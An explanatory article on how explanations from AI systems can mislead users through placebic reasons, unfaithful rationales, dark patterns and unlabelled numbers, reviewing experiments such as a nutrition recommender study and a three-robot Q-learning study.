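# How AI explanations mislead: unwarranted trust, wrong mental models and hidden power

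## What AI explanations are and how they can mislead without intent

An AI explanation is any account that an artificial intelligence system gives of its own output, such as a sentence, a number, a highlighted patch of an image or a page of visible reasoning. The field that designs and tests these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, traces the field to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were programs made of hand-written rules. Their designers wanted them to put their goals and strategies into words. Machine learning made this harder because a trained model consists of many numerical parameters that a computer adjusted to fit data, rather than rules that a person wrote.

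Designers mostly add explanations to help, but an explanation can mislead users without anyone intending it. It can make them more confident in a system than its record warrants, or give them a wrong idea of how the system works. It can also hide who decided which reasons to give.

### The kinds of explanation a user meets

| Kind | What the user sees | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary sentences | An online shop states that it recommends a tent because the customer bought a sleeping bag |
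| Feature attribution | A score or highlight for how much each input contributed to the output | A spam filter shades the words that counted most towards the label "spam" |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to differ for the output to change | A lender's website tells a refused applicant that €4,000 more in yearly income would have led to approval |
| Confidence number | An estimate of how likely the output is to be correct | A plant app labels a photograph "maple, 92%" |
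| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer | A chatbot compares three train connections on screen before it recommends one |

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, instead sort explanations by the question they answer: why the system gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, or how to get a different result. They also separate global explanations, which describe a whole model, from local ones, which concern a single output. All five examples in the table are local. The confidence number is a borderline case, and *Engaging with AI* (2025) tests it as a decision aid alongside textual explanations. It is included here because it gives a user who reads "92%" a reason to accept the answer.

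Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate process produces them after the output exists. According to Mohseni and colleagues, models simple enough for a person to read tend to perform worse on complicated data, so researchers kept the unreadable models and added another program to explain what they do. That program can be wrong about the model. A reasoning trace is not post-hoc in this sense, since it comes before the answer, but it may still fail to report what produced the answer.

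### Why people wanted explanations

One motive was managerial. In a review for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Mueller and colleagues describe decision makers who could understand a simple statistical model and defend it to executives, shareholders and regulators, but could no longer do so with deep neural networks. Another motive was to help the people affected by automated decisions. Someone who wants to contest a refused loan or a rejected job application needs to know what to contest. XAI researchers commonly cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, as the source of a legal right to explanation.

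The review also describes four obstacles that the computer scientist Ed Felten identified. An algorithm may be confidential, or it may be too complex for a layperson. It may use defensible information and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Or people may understand how it works but want to know how that is consistent with law or morality. Mueller and colleagues single out complexity as the obstacle XAI might help with, so much of what a refused applicant might want to know would remain unexplained.

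Mohseni and colleagues list four goals of explanations for users without technical training: understanding how the system works, trusting and relying on it, detecting bias, and knowing what personal data it uses. Their account of trust is ambiguous, because they write both that explanations can improve users' trust and that explanations let users calibrate their view of how accurate a system is. These two effects go together when the system is good but conflict when it is bad, because a well-informed user would trust a bad system less.

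### Plausible, faithful and understood

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, and plausible if a human observer finds it believable. *LExT* (2025), a proposal for scoring language models' explanations, makes a similar distinction. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the notice cites her income. If her income happens to be low, the notice will convince her, and probably the loan officer too, even though it is unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. For example, a printout of every parameter in the model would leave nothing out, but no reader would learn anything from it.

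Language models widen the gap between how plausible an explanation is and how faithful it is. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training makes their explanations of their own answers plausible by default, and that most evaluations of those explanations also assess plausibility. For reasoning traces, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) frames the issue as whether the intermediate steps capture the model's internal decision process or merely look coherent. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use proxies, such as deleting the words an explanation cites and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Ordinary users don't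 have even these proxies and can judge an explanation only by how plausible it seems.

The extreme case is the placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, such as "You see this result because our algorithm selected it for you."

Users build a mental model of an AI system from explanations and experience. This is an internal picture of how the system works, what it can do and where it fails. Researchers sometimes measure it by asking people to rate how well they understand the system. They can also show people a new input and ask them to predict the output, or whether the system will fail. Mohseni and colleagues count all of these as measures of mental models, but the ratings seem to be weak ones, because they record only a feeling of understanding, which the prediction tasks actually check.

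In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues that the same survey describes, how meaningful an explanation was to people changed how accurate they thought the system was, independently of the accuracy they had observed while using it. But according to the survey, Ribeiro and colleagues found that visual explanations reduced people's tendency to overestimate an image classifier and helped them choose a better one.

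Trust and reliance also differ. Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether a user accepts a particular output. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A driver who distrusts her satnav may follow it anyway because she is late. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

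Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong outputs that users accept. Underreliance means rejecting correct output. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when it is not. This standard is demanding because users must decide without knowing whether the AI is right.

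### Who chooses the reasons

The explanation provider is the party that decides what an explanation will contain, generates it and issues it. This is often the company that owns the system, and the person the explanation concerns may have no way to check it. Power asymmetry here means the advantage that those who build or run a system have over the people it affects, including the choice of what to explain. Trade secrecy adds to this advantage. Mueller and colleagues observe that where the law protects an algorithm as a secret, outsiders struggle to identify biases in lending, hiring, insurance and prison sentencing.

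*Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that assesses a bank customer's creditworthiness. To protect the company's reputation, the system shows the bank employee only the reasons that nobody could contest. Even if every reason shown is true, the employee ends up with a wrong mental model, and the customer cannot challenge a factor that neither of them has seen. How much this matters depends on whether the provider and recipient of the explanation want the same thing (a cooperative setting) or have opposed interests (an adversarial one).

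### Dark patterns and pitfalls

A dark pattern is a design made on purpose to trick users. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for user interfaces in general, and Chromik and colleagues carried it over to explanations. They took five types of trick from earlier work on interface design and worked out what each might look like:

- Nagging: a navigation app asks whether it may choose the best route and offers only "Not now" and "OK".
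- Obstruction: an explanation runs to many pages of technical language, so that users give up on it, or it mentions "factors such as" a few harmless ones and leaves out the sensitive ones.
- Sneaking: a maps app justifies a route by the shops along it, which turns the explanation into an advertisement.
- Interface interference: an automated investment adviser arrives with "hide explanations" already ticked.
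- Forced action: a shop reveals why it recommended a product only after the customer has ordered it.

These examples are thought experiments, and the paper does not measure how often companies do such things. It raises the concern that a legal duty to explain will lead to more of such behavior, much as privacy rules led to tedious cookie settings.

The preprint *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) introduced the term "explainability pitfall" for an unanticipated harmful effect of an explanation that arises although nobody intends to manipulate users. In the experiment it uses as an example, people thought a robot was intelligent because it displayed numbers they could not interpret. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and had not expected this. The journal version, *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), adds that the explanation itself is not the pitfall.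 According to both versions, a pitfall can exist without causing harm.

Intent distinguishes a dark pattern from a pitfall. If "dark pattern" means a deliberate trick, researchers who find accidental harm need another term to report it without accusing anyone. Having a term may also help reduce the harm, since Ehsan and Riedl think that people cannot reduce a harm they have not detected, or detect one for which they have no concept. The same design can be either a pitfall or a dark pattern. Anyone who learns that unexplained numbers inspire confidence can display numbers for that purpose, which turns the pitfall into a dark pattern.

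Ehsan and Riedl conclude that designers carry a high burden of accountability even for pitfalls they did not intend. A pitfall becomes apparent only after people have used the explanation and behaved in ways the designers did not expect, and the users may never find out that it affected them. The designers are therefore in a much better position to look for it. This seems right, and increasingly so over time, since a designer who shows users unexplained numbers today can hardly call the effect unforeseeable.

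Outsiders can seldom see a designer's intent. Chromik and colleagues run into this problem with models that have hundreds of input variables. They class two ways of showing those variables as dark patterns: listing them all, because it overwhelms the user, and showing a selection, because it may bias the user's mental model. An honest designer has to choose one of these, so the result can look exactly like a dishonest designer's work.

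The 2024 article makes the distinction between dark patterns and pitfalls even harder to apply. In the preprint, dark patterns came from bad-faith actors who set out to trick users. The journal version widens intent to include perverse incentives, such as a company putting growth and adoption ahead of responsible stewardship. A product team that never meant to mislead anyone may therefore have produced a dark pattern because of how its employer rewards it. Yet later in the same article, Ehsan and Riedl write that incentives to "prioritize adoption at all costs" can induce pitfalls. The same incentives can thus lead to either, and many commercial products presumably fall in the overlap. The distinction remains useful for assigning blame, but it gives little help in finding out whether a particular explanation does harm, which requires looking at what users do with it.

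### Measuring whether an explanation helped

In an invented case, an AI system advises on yes/no questions, so a user who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. Without explanations, users accept 70% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. These shares rise to 90% and 70% with explanations.

Following the scheme of Schoeffer and colleagues, final accuracy is the share of cases in which users accept correct advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. If the AI is right with frequency p, and users accept a fraction a of correct advice and a fraction w of wrong advice, then

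final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If the AI is right 70% of the time, people's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 67% without explanations and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% with them. If the AI is right only half the time, the same behaviour gives 65% without explanations and 60% with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right 70% of the time: advice accepted overall | 61% | 84% |
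| AI right 70% of the time: final accuracy | 67% | 72% |
| AI right 50% of the time: advice accepted overall | 55% | 80% |
| AI right 50% of the time: final accuracy | 65% | 60% |

The break-even point is an AI accuracy of 60%. Above that, the extra correct advice that users accept outweighs the extra wrong advice, and below it the reverse is true.

Agreement with the AI rises steeply in both halves of the table, so a researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the explanations worked in both settings, while one who measured only accuracy would conclude that they helped in one and hurt in the other, although users behaved identically. Neither measure alone shows whether the explanations helped users tell good advice from bad, and in this example they did not. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case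 from their general readiness to say yes. Its usual index of ability, d′, is 0.78 without explanations and 0.76 with them, which is practically no change. Users only became more willing to accept the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance in a way that separates losses from following the AI too often or too rarely from losses from failing to tell cases apart.

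*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which one of three conditions added a predicted outcome to the AI's recommendation. People in that condition overrode 29.1% of incorrect recommendations, compared with an average of 35.1% across all three conditions, and followed 83.8% of correct ones, compared with 81.6%. The two effects offset each other and accuracy did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the rise in overreliance.

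Even separate figures for correct and wrong advice don't show whether a user who accepted correct advice learned from it or already held the same view. To find out, most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right rejected wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start. They argue that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many workplaces never ask for an independent judgement before showing the AI's recommendation.

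## Explanations with no content: the nutrition recommender experiment

The term "placebic" comes from an experiment on queue-jumping. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter sit in a university library in New York, wait until someone was about to use the copying machine, and ask to go first. The experimenter gave some people a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), some an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some no reason. The second reason was empty because everyone who wants to use a copying machine has to make copies.

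The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The researchers counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if that person had fewer. The table shows the share of the 120 people who agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

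Langer and colleagues explained this with the idea of a script, a habitual sequence that people follow without attending to its details. The script here is roughly "favour plus reason, so say yes", and anything after the word "because" counts as a reason. People follow it only when little is at stake. If the favour is large, they listen, and an empty reason works no better than none.

Three quarters of the people who heard the empty reason for a large favour refused, but retellings often leave out this result, shown in the second row. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for example, wrote that people accepted almost any statement that had the form of an explanation, a summary that the linguist Mark Liberman discussed in Language Log's *Generalization and truth*.

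The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of only five people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) estimates that gap at 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 14. When he combines small and large favours, agreement is 37.5% without a reason and 50% with an empty one, a difference barely larger than its standard error. Even the claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones rests on an estimate of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

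Gelman searched for replications and found a partial one. In Folkes (1985), *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, experimenters also approached people at copying machines. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two other studies in the article included requests from the 1978 experiment, and neither reproduced its results. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous. The 1978 experiment is therefore useful for suggesting a hypothesis about AI explanations, but it is poor evidence for that hypothesis.

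### The nutrition recommender

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the hypothesis on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They wanted a low-risk, everyday equivalent of the small favour, so they chose a phone app that recommends meals to people who want to lose weight.

Thirty Germans aged 22 to 43, all with a background in IT, took part in the laboratory experiment. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of the app, which gave no explanations, placebic explanations or real ones. Each participant had to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months and disliked salad. After the participant typed in the mother's details, the app recommended a dish for each meal and offered two alternatives. For lunch it recommended a salad, so the participant had to choose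 between following the recommendation and respecting the mother's tastes.

One of the placebic explanations read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version explained at the same point that the algorithm works out calorie and nutritional needs and builds a plan from them. It also showed how certain the system was of a recommendation. The "real" explanations were informative but not faithful, because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm to do the calculation they described.

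Participants then rated questionnaire statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five statements measured trust in the app and its recommendations, and three measured how well participants felt they understood the algorithm.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
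| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On four of the five trust statements, the median answer was higher in both explanation groups than in the group without explanations. On the fifth, whether the app's information was believable, all three medians were the same. Real explanations still had some advantage, as six people who received them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group.

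The answers about understanding are perhaps more worrying than those about trust. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand, although the text contained nothing about how it worked.

The salad choices may not show that empty reasons also change behaviour, because the placebic text at this point contained a promise. All ten people without explanations avoided the salad because the mother disliked it. The four people in the placebic group who chose it said that they wanted the best result for her and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. The text they saw read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". Only the clause beginning with "since" is placebic. The promise of the best result bears directly on the choice, because the mother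 was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her result too much. The group without explanations apparently saw only that the app recommended the salad, so the promise alone could have persuaded the four who chose it.

### What ten people per group can establish

Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, allows a rough check. If placebic text had no effect on trust, a gap as large as 2 of 10 against 9 of 10 would arise by chance in about 0.5% of such experiments. For the salad, a gap as large as 0 of 10 against 4 of 10 would arise by chance in about 9%. So the difference in stated trust is probably not due to chance, at least for people like these using a similar app, but the difference in behaviour might be.

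The study cannot establish that placebic explanations work as well as real ones, although this is the finding people tend to remember. Four salads in each group is consistent with a true difference of 40 percentage points in either direction. Testing ten people can reveal a very large effect, but it can't show that two effects are equal. Eiband and colleagues write only that placebic explanations "may" produce similar trust. They also warn that their sample was not diverse and that the result might not carry over to financial products, for example.

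### Pupils who noticed

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert ran a similar comparison with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a maths practice website. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more. Twelve pupils saw a real explanation, which stated that the exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need and showed a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another twelve read that the site recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining thirteen saw only the recommendation.

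On the trust questionnaire, the placebic group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any measure, though in this sample it had the lowest median ratings for the site's competence and integrity. The group given real explanations scored higher than both other groups on a combined trust score, but not on a single direct question about trust.

Some pupils noticed that the placebo explanations were empty. One complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm", and another wanted to know why it was better to solve this exercise. But others were satisfied, and one gave almost exactly the kind of response Langer and colleagues had in mind: "Wiski says that the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm."

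Pupils without explanations accepted fewer recommendations than those with placebic ones (p = 0.039 in a one-sided test, so only just significant). The empty sentence seems to have raised reliance without raising the trust pupils reported in their questionnaires. Ooge and colleagues suggest an alternative, that pupils who got no reason preferred to choose from the full list of exercises, where each had a difficulty label. These labels may have served as a kind of explanation.

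The two studies also lead to opposite advice. Eiband and colleagues thought placebic text might serve as a placeholder until a system knows enough about a new user to give a real reason. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it may make the platform seem less honest. Their evidence for that is a non-significant difference between small groups, but the advice still seems sound, because any trust the placeholder creates comes before the system has given users grounds for it.

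### Reasons that look wrong

An explanation can also reduce confidence. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs that a simulated classifier had labelled "cat" or "dog". The classifier was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest. One group saw no explanations, a second saw red boxes over the features a person would use, such as the ears and snout, and a third saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur.

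The students then looked at 50 new photographs and predicted for each whether the classifier would get it right. Those who had seen the odd boxes expected significantly more failures than either of the other groups, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. They also gave lower direct estimates of the classifier's accuracy than students without explanations. Showing sensible boxes had no benefit over showing none.

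The two experiments used different kinds of "meaningless" explanations, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the nutrition study. A box over the grass shows users specifically what the classifier supposedly used, and it looks like the wrong thing to use. "Because the algorithm calculated it" gives them no such detail to object to. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) draws the same distinction, since its placebic explanations, unlike the odd boxes, do not go against what users expect.

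The students also had to inspect the boxes, because the experimenters asked them to rate how well each one explained the label. The nutrition app's users were not asked to assess its reasons until they had finished. The pupils on Wiski were somewhere in between, since they saw the same empty sentence five times. People may therefore accept an empty explanation they don't inspect, but lose trust when they inspect one that is visibly odd. This conjecture fits the results, but none of these AI experiments tested it by varying how closely people looked at the same empty explanation.

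Losing confidence because of an odd box can be reasonable. Nourani and colleagues describe their students as underestimating the system, and they did, compared with the accuracy they had observed. But the students had to make predictions about new photographs, and a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on those. Nourani and colleagues point out that an odd box could be a faithful report of what a model used. If so, it would warn users about a problem that a more plausible but unfaithful box would have hidden.

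In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022), explanations moved people's answers towards the AI's, but the quality of the explanations did not necessarily matter. Users of a deliberately poor system were more sensitive to explanation quality, perhaps because the system's bad predictions had made them suspicious.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, removed that cue by choosing tasks that people could hardly check, such as predicting from a list of measurements whether water was safe to drink. Their system guessed at random and was wrong half the time. Its explanations were unfaithful rather than empty, since they cited patterns in real data that had played no part in the guess, for instance that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. Among 162 participants, those who saw explanations had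 about twice the odds of switching to the system's answer after initially disagreeing with it, and they also reported more trust. Since no group saw placebic explanations, the experiment can't show whether the statistics persuaded people or whether any sentence would have had the same effect.

### Placebic explanations as a control

That gap is the reason for the nutrition study's most useful proposal, which is to compare real explanations with placebic ones and with none, as a drug trial compares a drug with a sugar pill. Otherwise researchers may attribute an effect to an explanation's content when it comes from simply having an explanation.

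Shymanski and colleagues have twice compared placebic and informative explanations that they wrote themselves. In the first experiment, an assistant taught people chess tactics. A placebic message read "This move is the most advantageous", which the learner already knew, while an informative one said that the move attacked the king and rook at once. Learners who got the informative messages did better on later puzzles.

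In the second, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security, the state pension, and then took a test without help. People rated placebic and informative explanations as equally satisfying. But those who had read informative explanations made smaller errors in the test than those who had read placebic ones. The placebic group did no better than people who had no explanations. With 63 people per group, this study provides firmer evidence than the nutrition study that readers' ratings can fail to show whether an explanation teaches anything.

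The effect of placebic text on trust is less consistent. According to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction*, Pias and colleagues found that it strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But Liu found that it raised trust only when people thought a human had given the explanation, and Lee and colleagues found that it made human content moderators seem less biased but did not do the same for AI moderators. If the pattern in Liu's and Lee's findings holds, a social habit learned from dealing with people may only partly carry over to machines.

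*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied a placebo control to explanations written by language models. A statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the forecast and its feature attributions into prose. The same two language models also stood in for human readers. They judged the size of the forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the placebo condition, they received a text about a different week.

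| | No text | Text for the right week | Text for another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Mean confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raises confidence. The results support this only weakly, because confidence rose by about a tenth of a point, and for the placebic text the rise narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The experiment also cannot show how people would react, because its readers were language models, which were rather old by 2026.

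The placebo in this experiment also differs from the one in the nutrition app because it makes many specific claims. The text describes the wrong week, and a careful reader could have caught the mismatch by checking it against the correct figures, which were available. The language models' confidence did not drop, although the students' confidence had dropped when they saw a box over the grass.

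## Numbers users could not interpret: the three-robot study

The nutrition app gave empty reasons, but in sentences that people could understand. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to an explanation they can't understand at all, a set of numbers without labels. Ehsan and Riedl use this robot experiment to illustrate explainability pitfalls.

Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped under a protective dome on another planet. Their food was in a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and only robots could fetch it. They couldn't control the robots and could only watch them on video. Six videos showed three robots succeeding and failing. The robots made exactly the same moves, because one program had planned them all, but each displayed something different on the way:

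- Robot A gave reasons in chatty English, with remarks such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!"
- Robot B announced each action, for instance "I will move right", and gave no reason.
- Robot C displayed only numbers.

One group was 96 students on an AI course at a large American university, who had already taken exams on the technique the robots used. The other was 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who reported knowing nothing about programming or AI. On a five-question test, the students averaged 4.73 correct answers and the workers 0.91. The groups were similar in age and level of education.

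Each participant ranked the robots from first to third, without ties, on five measures: how understandable the explanations were, how intelligent and how friendly the robot seemed, how confident they were that it could do its task, and how willing they were to give it another chance after it failed. They also had to justify every ranking in writing.

### What the numbers meant

The robots' program had learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for every action in every situation. A Q-value estimates how much reward the robot can expect in the long run if it takes that action now and chooses the best actions afterwards. After each practice move, the program corrects the entry for the action a that it took in situation s:

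new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward the robot just received, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. After training, the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

As an invented example, suppose that reaching the food earns a reward of 10, everything else earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. At one spot the table reads:

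| Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 8.1 |

The robot moves right. A user can see from the numbers that right ranked first and up second, but not why. If moving right leads safely to the food on the third move, its value is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. If it leads to the food on the second move, but with a 10% risk that a boulder destroys the robot on the way, its value is also 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1, where one 0.9 is now the chance of survival. Someone who had the whole table and knew where each move leads could tell these cases apart by following the values along the route, but Robot C displayed only the numbers for its current situation.

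Participants had even less information, because the researchers didn't tell them that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) had people rate explanations that used Q-values and explanations that gave the robot's estimated probability of success. In the example above, that probability would at least distinguish the safe route (100%) from the dangerous one (90%).

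Robot C's numbers were nevertheless the most faithful of the three displays, because they determined its moves. Robot A's reasons came from a separate program, trained on human explanations to produce plausible sentences about moves the robot had chosen on other grounds.

### How people ranked the robots

In the table below, ">" means that a group significantly preferred one robot to the next, and "=" means that the difference was not significant.

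| | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | A > B > C | A = B > C |
| Confidence | A > B = C | A = B > C |
| Second chance | A > B = C | A = B > C |
| Friendly | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| Intelligent | A > C > B | A = B = C |

Across all five measures, the numbers came last in both groups. The odds of a higher ranking were 1.6 times as great for Robot B as for Robot C among the AI students, and 6.9 times as great among the others. The one exception is intelligence. The students ranked Robot C as more intelligent than Robot B, although they found it harder to understand. The other group, which preferred B to C on everything else, showed no preference between them here. (A regression in the appendix does put Robot A ahead on intelligence in this group, but it still finds no difference between B and C.)

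Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The rankings alone only weakly support this. Robot B only announced its moves, so Robot C could easily seem more intelligent by comparison, and a ranking can't show how much anyone trusted Robot C in absolute terms. The correct answer on intelligence was a three-way tie, which the rules did not allow. But people guessing at random would not have favored the numbers as consistently as the students did, so the numbers do seem to have made the robot look more intelligent to them than plain announcements would have. The broader claim about misplaced trust depends on what participants wrote.

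### Why the numbers impressed both groups

Many AI students took mathematics as a sign of intelligence. One admitted not understanding Robot C's method but was impressed that it was using "some mathematical calculations". Another thought Robot C should in theory succeed more often than the others, despite having just watched all three succeed and fail in the same way.

The students also expected to use the numbers later to predict what the robot would do or to repair it. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," wrote one, who planned to diagnose the robot with techniques from the course. Ehsan and colleagues consider this a mistake, because Q-values do not show why the robot came to rate one action above another.

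This judgement seems a little harsh. A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and a few guessed that the numbers measured utility. Someone who knew which number belonged to which action could find where the robot overrated a dangerous move, even without learning why. One student claimed only that the numbers would be the most useful display for debugging if he or she understood them, which is probably true. Ehsan and colleagues also suggest letting users expand a written reason to see the Q-values when they need to debug a system. The students' mistake was to base their confidence on an understanding they only hoped to gain.

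Some people without an AI background reasoned in almost the opposite way and took their failure to understand the numbers as evidence that the robot was intelligent. "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote. Others thought that numbers were more precise than words and that precision was a sign of intelligence. According to Ehsan and Riedl, nobody in this group wanted to use the numbers to repair the robot.

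This group instead found an unexpected use for Robot B's announcements. The announcements gave no reasons, but people could compare them with what the robot did. One participant was reassured that it never said it was going right and then went down. This check is sensible but limited, because a robot can announce every move accurately and still go into the lava.

Ehsan and colleagues explain both reactions to the numbers as heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people apply without much deliberation. Students who had taken an AI course ranked Robot C higher than the other group did, significantly so for confidence, understandability and the second chance, which suggests that ignorance of AI is not the whole problem. People who learn more about AI may still trust numbers for a bad reason, though a different one.

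The researchers had not expected either reaction. They had included Robot C as a baseline for the robot that gave reasons, and assumed that unlabelled numbers would mean little to anyone.

They were less surprised that people liked Robot A, but that liking may be the larger pitfall. Participants compared it to a friend and wanted it to succeed. *Rationalization* (2017) reports an earlier comparison of three robots, in which one participant felt a connection with the reason-giving robot because of its "built-in personality". The AI students had more confidence in Robot A's ability than in that of either other robot, although it was no better at crossing the lava and its reasons came from a program that had no part in choosing the route. Ehsan and colleagues recommend such explanations for users who want to know what a robot is trying to achieve, but not for those who need to know how it works.

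### No food, no lava, no decision

Participants watched videos and gave opinions. They never had to decide whether to send a robot, follow its advice or stop it, so the study measured attitudes rather than reliance. Someone who calls Robot C intelligent might still refuse to depend on it, and the non-AI group's low rankings for confidence suggest that many would. The instructions also asked participants to pay special attention to the explanations, but users of a real product may barely read them.

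The written answers show that people reasoned in these ways, but not how often. Ehsan and colleagues mostly describe frequency with words like "many" and "a few". Two of the researchers developed the categories from the answers, which works reasonably well for discovering unexpected reactions but poorly for estimating how common they are.

The study also cannot establish that AI training caused the differences between the groups. The researchers could not randomly assign people to AI training, and university students may differ from online workers in other ways, such as their familiarity with technology. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose students partly because people form habits of interpretation during training, so the results may not apply to experienced engineers.

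Some other evidence suggests that background matters. In an ethnographic study they cite, business analysts took a system's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists wanted to know what kinds of errors lay behind it. But *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) says that knowledge of how users' characteristics relate to explanations is still limited.

### Making people think before they trust

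Ehsan and Riedl doubt that anyone can eliminate pitfalls, and propose ways to reduce them at three levels.

They recommend that researchers study explanations with a wider range of people and find out why each group reacts as it does. The three-robot study supports this recommendation, because if its researchers had collected only rankings, they might have concluded that numbers were unpopular and therefore harmless.

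Ehsan and colleagues want designers to create explanations that encourage reflection instead of acceptance. A system could ask users what-if questions, such as how the robot's Q-values would change if a boulder lay on the other side. They also suggest prompts or short delays that interrupt snap judgements, and practice with examples in which the numbers are faulty or gibberish. They concede that people dislike deliberating all the time, so designers have to choose when an interruption is worthwhile.

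Ehsan and Riedl also recommend seamful design, which means deliberately showing a system's limits and joins. Designers usually try to make technology seamless, so that users needn't think about what lies underneath. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) gives the example of a map of Wi-Fi coverage in a home. A seamless product would leave residents wondering why a video call keeps freezing in the kitchen. The map shows them that the signal there is weak, so they can take the call elsewhere.

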